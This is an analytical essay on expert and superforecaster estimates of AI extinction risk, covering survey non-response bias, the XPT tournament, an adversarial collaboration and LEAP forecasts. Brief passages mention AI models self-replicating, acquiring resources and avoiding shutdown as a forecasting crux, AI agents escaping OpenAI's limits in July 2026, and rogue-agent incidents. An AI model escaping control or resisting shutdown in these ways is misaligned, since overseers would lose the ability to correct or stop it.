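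### What non-response can explain

The most common objection to the AI Impacts survey is that people who fear AI were more likely to answer it. Unconcerned people could have declined to take part or given up partway through.

Dropout partway through the survey had almost no effect on the median extinction estimate. About 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. In the worst case AI Impacts considered, everyone who dropped out or skipped the extinction question was less worried than everyone who answered it. The true median would then be the current 45th-percentile answer, which is also 5%. Another 492 people opened the survey and answered nothing, but they could see only the first three pages, and extinction first came up on the third.

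That leaves about 15,200 people who never opened the survey. The invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, so most of them had little reason to expect questions about extinction. But it also named the organisers and linked to earlier surveys, which some of them will have recognised.

Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People who worked in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. The shortage of industry researchers has little effect on the overall median if industry and academia really have the same median, but it could distort the comparison between them, because we don't know whether the industry researchers who didn't reply resemble those who did. If people with valuable shares were too busy or too cautious to reply, the survey would have missed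 the group in which financial interest should have the most effect.

AI Impacts has a good argument that enthusiasts for AI safety didn't produce the 5% median. Respondents who had thought little about the social impact of very advanced AI also gave a median of 5%, and they are unlikely to have answered out of passion for the subject. Only 10.3% of respondents had given it "a great deal" of thought. Even if all of them had put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more, removing them would lower the share of respondents who did so only from 57.8% to 53%.

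Some sceptics may have avoided the survey because of their opinions. AI Impacts mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that they could make up about 10% of non-respondents, though it thinks the true figure is lower. If the figure were 10% and all these sceptics would have answered below 5%, the share of researchers at 5% or above would again fall to about 53%. Also removing everyone who had thought a great deal about the subject would lower that share to about 48% and bring the median below 5%.

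A modest bias would therefore be enough to change the headline figure. If researchers who put the chance at 5% or more were about 1.4 times as likely to answer as the others, they would make up only half of those invited. Response rates of roughly 17% and 13% would be enough, and the gap between academia and industry was larger. But a modest bias couldn't make concern look widespread if it were actually rare. Of the respondents, 38% gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. For the true share to be only 10%, those people would have had to be about 5.5 times as likely to answer as everyone else.

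Other surveys don't settle the matter. The 2016 AI Impacts survey had a somewhat higher response rate and found the same median of 5% for extremely bad outcomes. But in 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked a similar question of people who had published at two of the same conferences. About 20% replied, and their median, which Grace and colleagues cite, was 2%. The medians may differ because opinions changed between the surveys or because different kinds of people chose to answer.

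The most direct check for non-response bias would be to choose a few hundred non-respondents at random, pay them well and ask them only the extinction question from the survey. If most of them replied and their median was also about 5%, non-response would no longer be a serious objection. The researchers would also have to ask them how much of their wealth was in AI shares, and include enough people from the leading AI companies to compare them with academics.

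## What forecasting tournaments show about stubborn disagreement

The AI Impacts survey took about 15 minutes, a short time to consider human extinction. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the XPT, which tested whether experts would disagree less if they spent months on the question and had to answer people who saw it differently. Its two main groups, superforecasters and domain experts, were still far apart when it ended.

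### How the tournament worked

The XPT ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats, climate change or long-run risks in general. (A summary of the AI results by Rose Hadshar and the institute swaps the two figures, but it also counts answers from 88 superforecasters, so there can't have been only 80.)

All participants estimated the chances of catastrophe and extinction from several sources by 2030, 2050 and 2100. They also answered a random selection of 45 shorter-run questions, such as what the largest AI training run would cost by 2024. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, describes the procedure in an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants first made their forecasts in private. Superforecasters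 and experts then worked in separate teams and revised their answers. In the third stage, the organisers merged these teams so that the two groups had to argue with each other. Finally, each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Participants explained their reasoning at every stage, writing more than five million words in total, and the organisers gave cash prizes to those whose teammates found their explanations most useful.

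Paying people for accuracy is straightforward when the outcome will soon be known. The institute set money aside for questions that resolve in 2024 or 2030 and used a proper scoring rule, a formula that rewards people for stating what they believe. One such rule penalizes people by the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, which is counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes an event has a 10% chance can expect a penalty of 0.09 if she says 10% (0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1²) and 0.13 if she says 30%, so exaggerating would cost her money.

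Forecasters won't wait until 2100 for a bonus, so for the distant questions the institute used reciprocal scoring, which pays people for predicting other people's forecasts. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) explains that if the people whose answers you must predict are careful and well informed, and they expect the same of you, your best strategy is to work out the true answer as well as you can. This fails if participants collude or guess lazily. It also depends on whose answer you have to predict. Karger points out that if you had to predict what a random New Yorker thinks about a complicated subject, you might do best to say 50%.

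In an experiment with 1,500 members of the public, people paid for matching superforecasters' answers (reciprocal scoring) were about as accurate as people paid for accuracy, and both groups did better than people who weren't paid for either. But the experiment used short-run questions, and there is little evidence that reciprocal scoring improves forecasts for dates decades away.

On each long-run question, XPT participants gave their own forecast and then predicted the forecasts of superforecasters and of experts in the field. According to Karger, the institute paid only for the two predictions, and the published results mostly use participants' own, unpaid forecasts. A participant who put extinction at 40% could therefore keep that forecast without losing money, as long as she predicted the two groups' forecasts well.

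### The estimates for AI

The table shows the median forecasts that Hadshar reports. About 30 AI specialists answered as domain experts. Extinction meant a world population below 5,000.

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | Domain experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
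| Extinction | Domain experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' median estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe by 2100 is about six times the superforecasters', and their median for extinction is about eight times as high. For extinction by 2030, the experts' median is 200 times the superforecasters', although both are tiny. The AI Impacts survey found no such gap between academics and industry researchers.

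People within each group disagreed even more. In the institute's data, the highest superforecaster estimate of extinction by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one. Much of that range consists of very small numbers, and someone who types one in a billion may mean much the same as someone who types one in a million. All but two of the AI experts gave estimates that ranged from about one in a thousand to near certainty.

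The format of a question can greatly change people's estimates of small probabilities. The institute also surveyed members of the public, whose median for extinction by AI by 2100 was 2%. When it asked the same people again and showed them the known probabilities of some rare events, their median fell to one in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower. In a follow-up, several people chose the lowest number on the list, perhaps because they had no better way of saying "very unlikely". Karger had not tried this on superforecasters or experts, who are more used to thinking about probabilities, so it is unclear how much of the eightfold gap between the two groups comes from different habits with small numbers.

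Disagreement about the speed of AI progress explains part of the gap. The experts expected an advanced AI system by 2046 and the superforecasters by 2060. They disagreed more about the consequences. The experts gave a 25% chance that world economic output would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070. Among those who answered, the experts' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 2% to 6%, and the superforecasters' rose from 0.225% to 1%. The experts' median was still about six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times. For extinction by 2200, under the same assumption, the medians were 7% and 3%. Much of the dispute therefore seems to be about how quickly AGI would lead to disaster. However, only 23 experts answered these questions,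 and the survey didn't define extinction.

### Who took part

About 500 people applied to join as experts, and the institute chose those with the most relevant backgrounds. Karger calls the group a convenience sample, meaning it was made up of people who were available and willing and doesn't represent AI experts in general.

The experts and superforecasters also differed in their ties to effective altruism. About 42% of experts and 9% of superforecasters said they had attended an effective altruism meetup, according to a passage of the full report that a reader quotes in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. If those percentages apply to all participants, about 34 of the 42 attendees were experts. Comparing the two groups therefore partly compares a community that worries about AI with people outside it. Attending a meetup may have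 raised some people's estimates, or people who were already worried may have been more likely to attend. The institute could separate community from expertise by comparing AI experts who had attended a meetup with those who hadn't, but with about 30 AI experts the result would be imprecise.

The gap may also reflect who chose to take part in the tournament. Three superforecasters told Karger they didn't want to take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks. Some of the most worried experts may have felt too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend months forecasting them. If so, the superforecasters who took part were more worried than superforecasters in general, and the experts less worried than other experts, so the true gap is wider than the one in the table.

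Another reader of the announcement gives dropout rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. Karger confirms that many more experts than superforecasters dropped out, but he gives no figures. The same reader suggests that signing up was a more unusual choice for an expert than for a superforecaster, who already forecasts in their spare time. The experts who joined might therefore be unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI will kill everyone. The institute could have tested this by giving both groups a personality questionnaire.

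### What months of argument changed

Before participants saw each other's forecasts, the median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 6% among the AI experts and 0.5% among the superforecasters. By the end of the tournament, the medians had fallen to 3% and 0.38%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times.

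The institute concludes that few minds changed, which is slightly surprising because halving an estimate is a substantial change. Karger cautions that the change is statistically significant only if each forecast is independent of the others, and people who have argued on the same team for weeks don't forecast independently. He adds that growing public attention to AI safety may have reassured some experts, regardless of what their opponents said. Dropout also makes the change hard to interpret, although Karger thinks the people who left wouldn't have changed their minds much.

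Karger read the participants' exchanges as they happened and found some excellent, while others reminded him of two ten-year-olds arguing about something they didn't understand. Sometimes an expert would cite the estimates in *The Precipice*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster would reply that one philosopher's opinion wasn't evidence. In a comment below the announcement, one participant wrote that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. It is therefore possible that the participants didn't converge because they hardly talked to one another.

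### Did participants look for confirmation?

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, argue that the deadlock would be puzzling among Bayesians, who adjust their beliefs in proportion to the strength of the evidence, but less so among people who looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought "as the risks of embarrassing accuracy feedback receded". Someone forecasting an exam score for 2024 will soon find out if she is wrong, so she has more reason to look for evidence against her view than she would if she were forecasting for 2100. If this is right, attitudes, temperament and loyalty to colleagues can influence estimates of catastrophe more than they can influence short-range forecasts.

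In support, Karger and colleagues report that the strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme long-range forecasts, but not short-range ones. These believers also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk.

The first finding has an innocent explanation, since the danger may really be decades away. Someone who expects dangerous AI in 2060 should make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. Small differences of opinion also compound. If one forecaster expects some measure of AI's abilities to grow by 10% a year and another expects 20%, their forecasts will differ by a factor of 1.2 after two years and nearly 900 after 78 years. Karger makes a similar point in the interview, saying that the start of an exponential curve is hard to tell from a flat line.

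Experts and superforecasters disagreed more about later dates by one measure but not by another. In percentage points, they were furthest apart on 2100, but the ratio between their medians was greatest for 2030, when feedback will come soonest. The 2030 ratio may be unreliable because the numbers are so small. Still, anyone arguing that disagreement grows as feedback gets further away has to say which scale they are using and why.

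If people assume that others think roughly as they do, we would expect those with high forecasts to overestimate other people's. They can make this error without searching for confirming evidence. The error is also easier to see in worried people because their guesses can miss by more. If the experts' median is 3%, an expert who believes 40% might guess that it is 20% and miss by 17 percentage points, whereas a sceptic who believes 0.001% and guesses too low can't miss by more than 3 points.

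In both groups, the people who best predicted others' forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. The best-scoring fifth of AI experts had a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for all the AI experts. This is weak evidence that people who understand others better also understand AI better, because that fifth consists of only five people and, if scores depend on percentage points, the same asymmetry gives sceptics an advantage. Superforecasters also outscored experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they may know.

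People can reason as Bayesians and still deadlock. Suppose a superforecaster at 0.38% and an expert at 3% both learn something that they agree doubles the odds of extinction. They should move to about 0.76% and 5.8%, which leaves the ratio between their odds unchanged. Shared evidence brings that ratio closer to one only if they disagree about the strength of the evidence. It is still puzzling that each side hardly moved after learning that many thoughtful people disagreed with it. A Bayesian could ignore that disagreement only by thinking that the other side had little insight into the subject. Each side had a reason to think so, since the experts knew more about AI and the superforecasters had a better forecasting record.

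If the confirmation account is correct, it should apply to sceptics too. Superforecasters will not face embarrassment in 2100 either if their forecasts are wrong, and each year without a catastrophe will feel to them like a success, though it is only weak evidence. Extreme scepticism is harder to see because 0.0001% and 0.38% look almost the same in percentage points, even though the odds differ by a factor of about 3,800. A fair test would measure extremeness in odds and check whether the strongest sceptics underestimated other people's forecasts.

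Researchers could test Karger and colleagues' explanation more directly by counting how often, in the five million words of argument, each participant raised a point against their own forecast. If fear of feedback keeps people honest, both sides should have raised fewer such points when forecasting more distant dates. Until someone does this, the explanation is plausible but no better supported than the alternative that people honestly disagreed about the distant future.

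### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

One criticism of the XPT was that participants had too many subjects to cover and too little contact with each other. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute therefore ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The institute recruited 11 sceptics who had given very low estimates in the XPT, nine of them superforecasters. The 11 concerned participants were domain experts recommended by people in effective altruism and by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. *Risk Analysis* published the study in 2025.

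The sceptics and the concerned participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and talking, partly on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. They estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Some of that movement had little to do with the discussion. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

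Poor communication is a weak explanation for this deadlock. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, and the sceptics spent the equivalent of two working weeks on the subject.

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. The best one for bringing the groups together was whether an independent evaluator would conclude that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave such a finding about a 1% chance, and it would raise their estimate of existential catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%.

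A crux is only useful if people think the surprising answer might come. A consistent forecaster can't expect her estimate to rise on average, because then she should raise it now. Her current estimate must be the average of what she would believe after a yes and after a no, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. The typical sceptic gives a yes a 1% chance and would raise her estimate to 1% if it came, so a no must take her to about 0.09%. She therefore expects the answer to change her estimate very little. For the pair of participants in the middle of the institute's ranking, the crux would narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average, or by about 5%.

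The estimate assumes that people know how they would react to news they haven't had, and it considers one crux at a time. Several surprises in the same direction might change minds much more. After AI agents escaped OpenAI's limits in July 2026, a 1% chance looks low, although the crux requires an evaluator's verdict on all three abilities. Asking the sceptics again now would show whether they have changed their estimates as much as they said they would.

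Another informative crux for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. The institute thinks this is mainly because people would assume their peers had learned something new, but it could also come from a wish to agree with colleagues. Either way, the 22 estimates are not independent.

The groups' estimates were much closer when the institute asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of bad outcomes, including extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the world's population, and very low human well-being. The sceptics' median estimate was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would exceed human performance in nearly all economically relevant work by 2100.

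The institute interprets this as evidence that the groups disagree mostly about timing. Timing is probably part of it, but the question changed both the period and the outcomes, and either change might explain the agreement. A sceptic could think that AI will make many people miserable and still consider extinction almost impossible. But the two sides' explanations suggest that timing matters. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants pointed out that the arrival of humans, a more intelligent species, had quickly led to the extinction of many large animals. They were also more willing to trust long theoretical arguments, which the sceptics considered a poor guide to the future.

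A simple like or dislike of AI does not explain the disagreement in this group. Karger says that the concerned participants were more confident than the sceptics that human well-being would be high if powerful AI arrived and humanity survived. The affect heuristic predicts the opposite, that people who see more risk see less benefit. The institute chose these 22 people for their extreme views on risk, so their answers can't show how views of risk and benefit are related among AI experts generally.

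### Checking the short-range forecasts

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute published the results in September 2025 and summarises them in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual results on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

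| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four results favour the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters' on the speed of AI progress, but they aren't independent, because language models improved faster than expected and that affected all four. If they were independent, together they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. The actual evidence is much weaker, perhaps not far above the factor of two to four that each result provides alone.

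Experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate overall, and individual participants in both groups did no better than a simple forecast that nothing would change. The experts did worse on climate technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. Specialists in both AI and climate technology expected faster change than superforecasters did, and they were closer to the truth in AI, where change came quickly.

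The institute also checked whether people who made more accurate short-range forecasts gave higher or lower estimates of long-range risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This was predictable, because worried and unworried participants had made similar short-range forecasts, so their accuracy could not differ much. Thirty-eight questions also give only a rough measure of a person's skill, which makes any real correlation harder to find.

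The result is evidence against the ideas that worried people are generally careless forecasters and that sceptics are generally blind to change, because either flaw should have made that group less accurate. But it doesn't help to decide between the confirmation account and honest disagreement about the long range, since both predict that the two sides will look alike in the short range.

More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts gave it 9%. If he does, the experts will again have been closer on the speed of AI progress, but the two groups could still disagree about whether AGI is likely to kill anyone.

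## Optimism and pessimism across unrelated hazards

Participants in the XPT forecast the dangers of nuclear weapons, disease and other hazards as well as AI. If a gloomy temperament explains some people's high estimates for AI, those people should also give high estimates for hazards that have little connection to AI.

Writers on the tournament often use words for temperament without having measured it. Karger and colleagues call the specialists "more pessimistic" than the superforecasters. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the tournament's data, describes differences between forecasts as levels of optimism or pessimism. In both cases the words refer to the forecasts, and someone who thinks one disaster is likely may be optimistic about everything else.

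### What dispositional optimism is

Dispositional optimism is a lasting, general expectation that good things will happen. Psychologists usually measure it with the Life Orientation Test, which Michael Scheier and Charles Carver published in 1985 and revised with a colleague in 1994. In the revised version, people rate their agreement with ten statements, such as "In uncertain times, I usually expect the best." Three statements are optimistic, three are pessimistic and four are fillers that disguise the test's purpose. Researchers reverse the ratings of the pessimistic statements and add them to the ratings of the optimistic ones. Each rating is worth 0 to 4, so scores run from 0 to 24.

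Most of these statements are about the respondent's own life. A person can expect a happy old age and still think humanity will handle dangerous technology badly, so even a perfect measure of dispositional optimism might predict estimates of catastrophe only weakly.

Unrealistic optimism is the belief that one's own chances are better than other people's. In 1980 the psychologist Neil Weinstein asked 258 students to compare their chances of experiencing 42 events with their classmates'. On average they thought that good events were more likely to happen to them and bad events less likely. A class can't have better prospects than its own average, so Weinstein could show that the group was wrong without tracking what happened to the students. Lu and colleagues' study of habitual emotions used the same kind of comparison. People can't make this error about extinction, because everyone has the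 same chance of surviving it.

A low estimate can also come from an argument. LeCun calls incidents with rogue agents preventable and blames bad test environments, and even a pessimist could accept that claim about engineering. An estimate that rests on an argument should change when the argument fails. Suppose an engineer gives AI catastrophe a 0.1% chance because she believes people can always switch a system off. If she sees a system that nobody can switch off, her estimate should rise. If she instead finds a new reason for 0.1% every time the old one fails, her temperament or her attitude toward AI becomes a more plausible explanation for the estimate.

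### Do the same people worry about everything?

The Forecasting Research Institute says in its announcement of the XPT results that predictions of risk were "highly correlated across topics". Participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for biological risks and nuclear weapons. A general disposition would produce this pattern.

The announcement gives no correlation coefficients, so it doesn't show how much of the variance in people's AI estimates can be explained by their other estimates. It also doesn't report whether the correlations held among superforecasters and among experts separately. Suppose every expert gave 3% for extinction by AI and 0.5% for extinction by nuclear war, and every superforecaster gave 0.38% and 0.07%. The correlation across all participants would be perfect, even though everyone within each group gave the same estimates. It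 would reflect only the difference between the two groups, so it wouldn't be evidence that temperament affects the estimates.

The table shows where the groups' medians differed. Its figures come from *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* and from those Karger gave Rodriguez and Harris. Each hazard has a different group of specialists.

| Event by 2100 | Specialists | Superforecasters | Ratio |
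|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by AI | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |
| Extinction by nuclear weapons | 0.5% | 0.07% | About 7 |
| Extinction by causes outside human control, such as asteroids | 0.004% | Almost the same | About 1 |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 |
| Catastrophe from engineered pathogens | 3% | 0.8% | 3.8 |
| Catastrophe from natural pathogens | 0.85% | 1% | 0.9 |

If the specialists were simply gloomier people, they should have given higher estimates for asteroids and natural epidemics too. Karger had thought before the tournament that experts might be more worried about everything, and he takes the agreement on asteroids as evidence against that. But forecasters can consult a long record of asteroid impacts and a record of epidemics, so they have less need to rely on a general outlook, just as Ganzach's financial analysts relied less on an overall impression when they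 knew the stock. Any effect of temperament would therefore have been hardest to see in the hazards on which the groups agree.

Forecasts of good outcomes offer a better test, because a pessimist should consider them unlikely as well as considering disasters likely. The XPT's AI experts gave much higher probabilities than the superforecasters to both catastrophe and explosive economic growth. LEAP's results are also hard to explain by temperament. In spring 2026 its superforecasters were more likely than its experts to expect AI to be good for the United States. Yet the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that in the next wave, from 19 May to 10 June, the superforecasters gave a higher probability of an AI event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. Their median forecast was 70%, against 62% for the experts. Generally optimistic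 people should have given the lower figure. These are comparisons between groups, however, and individual experts may still differ in temperament.

### Weak institutions and connected hazards

Karger suggests that a person's worry about several hazards might also come from their views on how fragile the world is, whether regulation will work, and whether countries can cooperate on complex problems. Someone who expects governments to fail at regulation and cooperation has good reason to fear AI, engineered viruses and nuclear weapons, but little reason to fear asteroids more than other people do. This explanation fits the table at least as well as pessimism does.

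Karger would like to ask forecasters how close the world came to nuclear catastrophe during the Cold War. He suspects that people who fear AI think it came close, while sceptics think it didn't. Historians can use documents to debate the answer, which is an advantage, but the question doesn't fully separate belief from temperament. Pessimists and optimists may interpret the same incident differently, either as a near miss or as evidence that a safety system worked. Among toxicologists, those who thought that people in authority abuse their power gave somewhat higher risk ratings, and nobody knows whether that opinion came from experience or temperament.

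Hazards can also be correlated because one causes another. An expert who thinks AI will soon be able to help amateurs design viruses should raise her estimates for both pandemics and AI. Other hazards can also affect AI risk. In the eight-week study of sceptics and worried participants, the worried group said that a war between major powers by 2030, lasting at least a year, would greatly change their estimates of AI risk. Karger thinks this is because such a war might push governments to invest heavily in AI.

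The LEAP experts expect AI to affect many other hazards. Their median forecast for the cybercrime losses that Americans report to the FBI in 2031 is $46 billion if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if rapidly. Under rapid progress, the median expert also sees a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the eight democracies among today's ten largest economies will have become authoritarian by 2040. Anyone who shares these views and expects rapid progress should worry more about cybercrime and authoritarianism than a colleague who expects slow progress, even if the two are equally optimistic by temperament. The Cold War question avoids this problem because AI can't have made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous.

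### Habits of using numbers

Two people can hold the same opinion and express it with very different numbers. Suppose both consider extinction by AI very unlikely and extinction by nuclear war even less likely. One thinks in percentages and writes 2% and 1%, while the other thinks in lottery odds and writes 0.002% and 0.001%. The first person's estimates are a thousand times higher for both hazards, so a survey of many such people would find a strong correlation between the two sets of estimates even if temperament had no effect on them.

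People who call themselves optimists about AI can still give high estimates of its risk. Karger recalls that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, told a *New York Times* podcast that she had to be an optimist about AI and would lean towards a lower risk. When asked whether she thought the chance of extinction was zero, she said it was perhaps 15%, five times the median estimate of the XPT's AI experts.

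The XPT's survey of the public shows how large the effect of such habits can be. Between rounds, the median probability given for extinction by AI fell from 2% to one in 30 million, and the median for extinction from any cause fell from 5% to one in 15 million. Before the second round, the researchers had shown people the probabilities of eight or ten rare events, expressed as odds such as "one in 300,000". It is very unlikely that people's optimism changed enough during the survey to explain such large drops.

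The second round changed both the answer format and the examples people saw. Readers of the institute's announcement disagree about which mattered more. One argues that people see odds mostly in lotteries and percentages mostly in elections, so each format suggests its own range of answers. Another thinks the long list of very rare events had the larger effect. To separate the two effects, researchers would need four groups, one for each combination of format (percentages or odds) and examples (shown or not shown).

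Lower answers aren't necessarily more accurate. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) recommends frequencies such as "5 in 10,000" for probabilities below 1%, but warns against asking people to compare "1 in x" figures. Some readers think 1 in 700 is more likely than 1 in 500 because 700 is larger. Examples can also push an estimate up. When Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies of a bee or wasp sting, she guessed less than one in a million. After he told her that the figure for lightning was about one in 300,000, she raised her answer to one in 70,000. The true figure is about one in 50,000.

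Median estimates of extinction risk can also be unstable when the question format stays the same. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* describes two identically worded surveys by Spencer Greenberg, each of more than 200 people recruited on the same website. One median was 1% and the other 0.00001%, a 100,000-fold difference. One possible reason is that respondents fall into two groups of similar size, one choosing ordinary percentages and the other the smallest number offered, so the median depends on which group is slightly larger.

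Experts are probably less susceptible to this, but they aren't immune. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) asked some AI researchers in which year an event would reach a given probability, and others how probable it would be by a given year. The questions are logically equivalent, but the wording affected the answers to every forecast in the survey. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expects odds to have less effect on the XPT's participants than on the public, because most experts had already formed considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. A reader replied that even if odds lowered the superforecasters' estimates only a thousandfold, a far smaller effect than in the public survey, that would still transform the results.

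Researchers could separate habits of using numbers from pessimism by asking about rare good events, such as a person's chance of winning a large lottery prize or living to 110. Someone who never gives a probability below 1% will overestimate these events as well as the disasters, while a pessimist should overestimate only the disasters. Asking only about rare causes of death wouldn't separate the two, since Johnson and Tversky's sad stories raised people's estimates of those too.

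### Dividing AI risk by total risk

In the public survey, people's estimates fell enormously after the researchers introduced the odds, but the median for AI only moved from 40% to 50% of the median for all causes. The ratio between two estimates can therefore be informative even when the estimates themselves are not.

LEAP's June 2026 results use a ratio of this kind. The institute asked for the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI and of a catastrophe from any cause, and divided each respondent's first answer by the second. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is merely a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The experts' median forecasts for an AI catastrophe were:

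| AI progress by 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Under rapid progress, the median estimated probability of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 was 15%. The median expert attributed 67% of the total risk to AI under rapid progress and about 30% under slow progress.

Dividing a person's estimate of AI risk by their estimate of total risk removes any factor that multiplies all their estimates equally. Suppose an even-tempered forecaster puts the risk from AI at *a* and the risk from everything else at *o*, and a gloomy colleague multiplies both by *g*. As long as the risks are small enough to add, the colleague's share for AI is *ga*/(*ga* + *go*), which equals *a*/(*a* + *o*) because *g* cancels. If the even-tempered forecaster estimates 1% for AI and 2% in total, and the gloomy one estimates 10% and 20%, both attribute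 half of the risk to AI.

Temperament alone can't explain why the median for 2100 is five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress, because experts don't change temperament between one question and the next. An expert who matched the slow-progress medians exactly would put the risk from AI at 2% and AI's share of the total risk at 30%, which implies a total of 6.7%, with 4.7% from all other causes. One who matched the rapid-progress medians would put other causes at 5%. Real respondents needn't match the medians in this way, but the figures are consistent with experts changing their estimates of AI's danger between scenarios while keeping their estimates of other dangers about the same.

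However, pessimism may not raise every risk estimate by the same factor. If it has the most influence where evidence is thinnest, it will raise estimates for AI more than estimates for nuclear war. For example, one forecaster might put the risk from AI at 2% and the risk from everything else at 2%. Another who differs only in being more pessimistic might quadruple the first figure and double the second, giving 8% and 4%. AI's share of the total risk would then be 67% instead of 50% because of temperament alone.

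The share also depends on how people classify a catastrophe with several causes. Two experts might agree that there is a 3% chance of an AI system killing a tenth of humanity by itself, a 3% chance of terrorists doing so with a virus that AI helped them design, and a 3% chance of nuclear war doing so. If one counts the virus as an AI catastrophe and the other doesn't, their shares are 67% and 33%, although they differ only in how they label the virus. The institute's summary describes the event both as "directly caused by AI" and as "AI-related", which could lead to different classifications. Respondents with high shares argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine a catastrophe without it. Those with lower shares treated the other dangers as substantial in their own right.

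Dividing AI risk by total risk also counts the AI estimate twice, because the total includes AI. In the XPT, dividing the medians gives AI 38% of the superforecasters' extinction risk and 50% of the experts', so a nearly eightfold disagreement about AI almost disappears. This is partly because AI makes up so much of the total that an expert with a high estimate for AI will have a high total for that reason alone. For catastrophe, AI is a smaller part of the superforecasters' total, and the gap between the shares is wider, at 24% and 60%. The experts' shares are rough, because AI specialists supplied the estimate for AI and all the experts supplied the total. Dividing AI risk by the risk from everything else would avoid the overlap.

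Even a perfectly measured ratio would not separate experts' knowledge of AI from their feelings about it. An expert who dislikes AI and one who has found a real flaw in its safeguards would both assign AI a high share of total risk, even if neither was a pessimist.

### Measuring experts' personalities

Giving experts a personality questionnaire and comparing the results with their estimates would test the role of temperament more directly than comparing their forecasts of several hazards. One reader of the XPT announcement predicted that participants worried about AI would score higher on neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxious and distressed. He thought this trait might amount to a strong prior belief that the world is dangerous, which could explain why worried and unworried participants agreed about the next few years but not about the distant future.

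AE Studio, a technology company that also does research on AI alignment, has collected this kind of data in a survey of about 125 alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems do what people intend (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024, *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*). The survey covered personality traits and demographics. In a later comment, Berg says the team trained a statistical model that used respondents' personality, values and moral views to predict whether they supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. The most useful predictor was the score for liberty, which reflects how much someone objects to domination and coercion. Liberty is one of the "moral foundations" that some psychologists use to classify people's moral concerns.

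This is evidence about a policy preference. A researcher might oppose a pause because she thinks the danger is small, or because she thinks it is large but objects to governments telling people what they may build. The liberty score could predict the second kind of opposition even if it were unrelated to researchers' stated probabilities of catastrophe. Being the best of many predictors also doesn't make a variable a good one, especially in a sample of 125 people who mostly gave the same answer, which Berg says was support for a pause.

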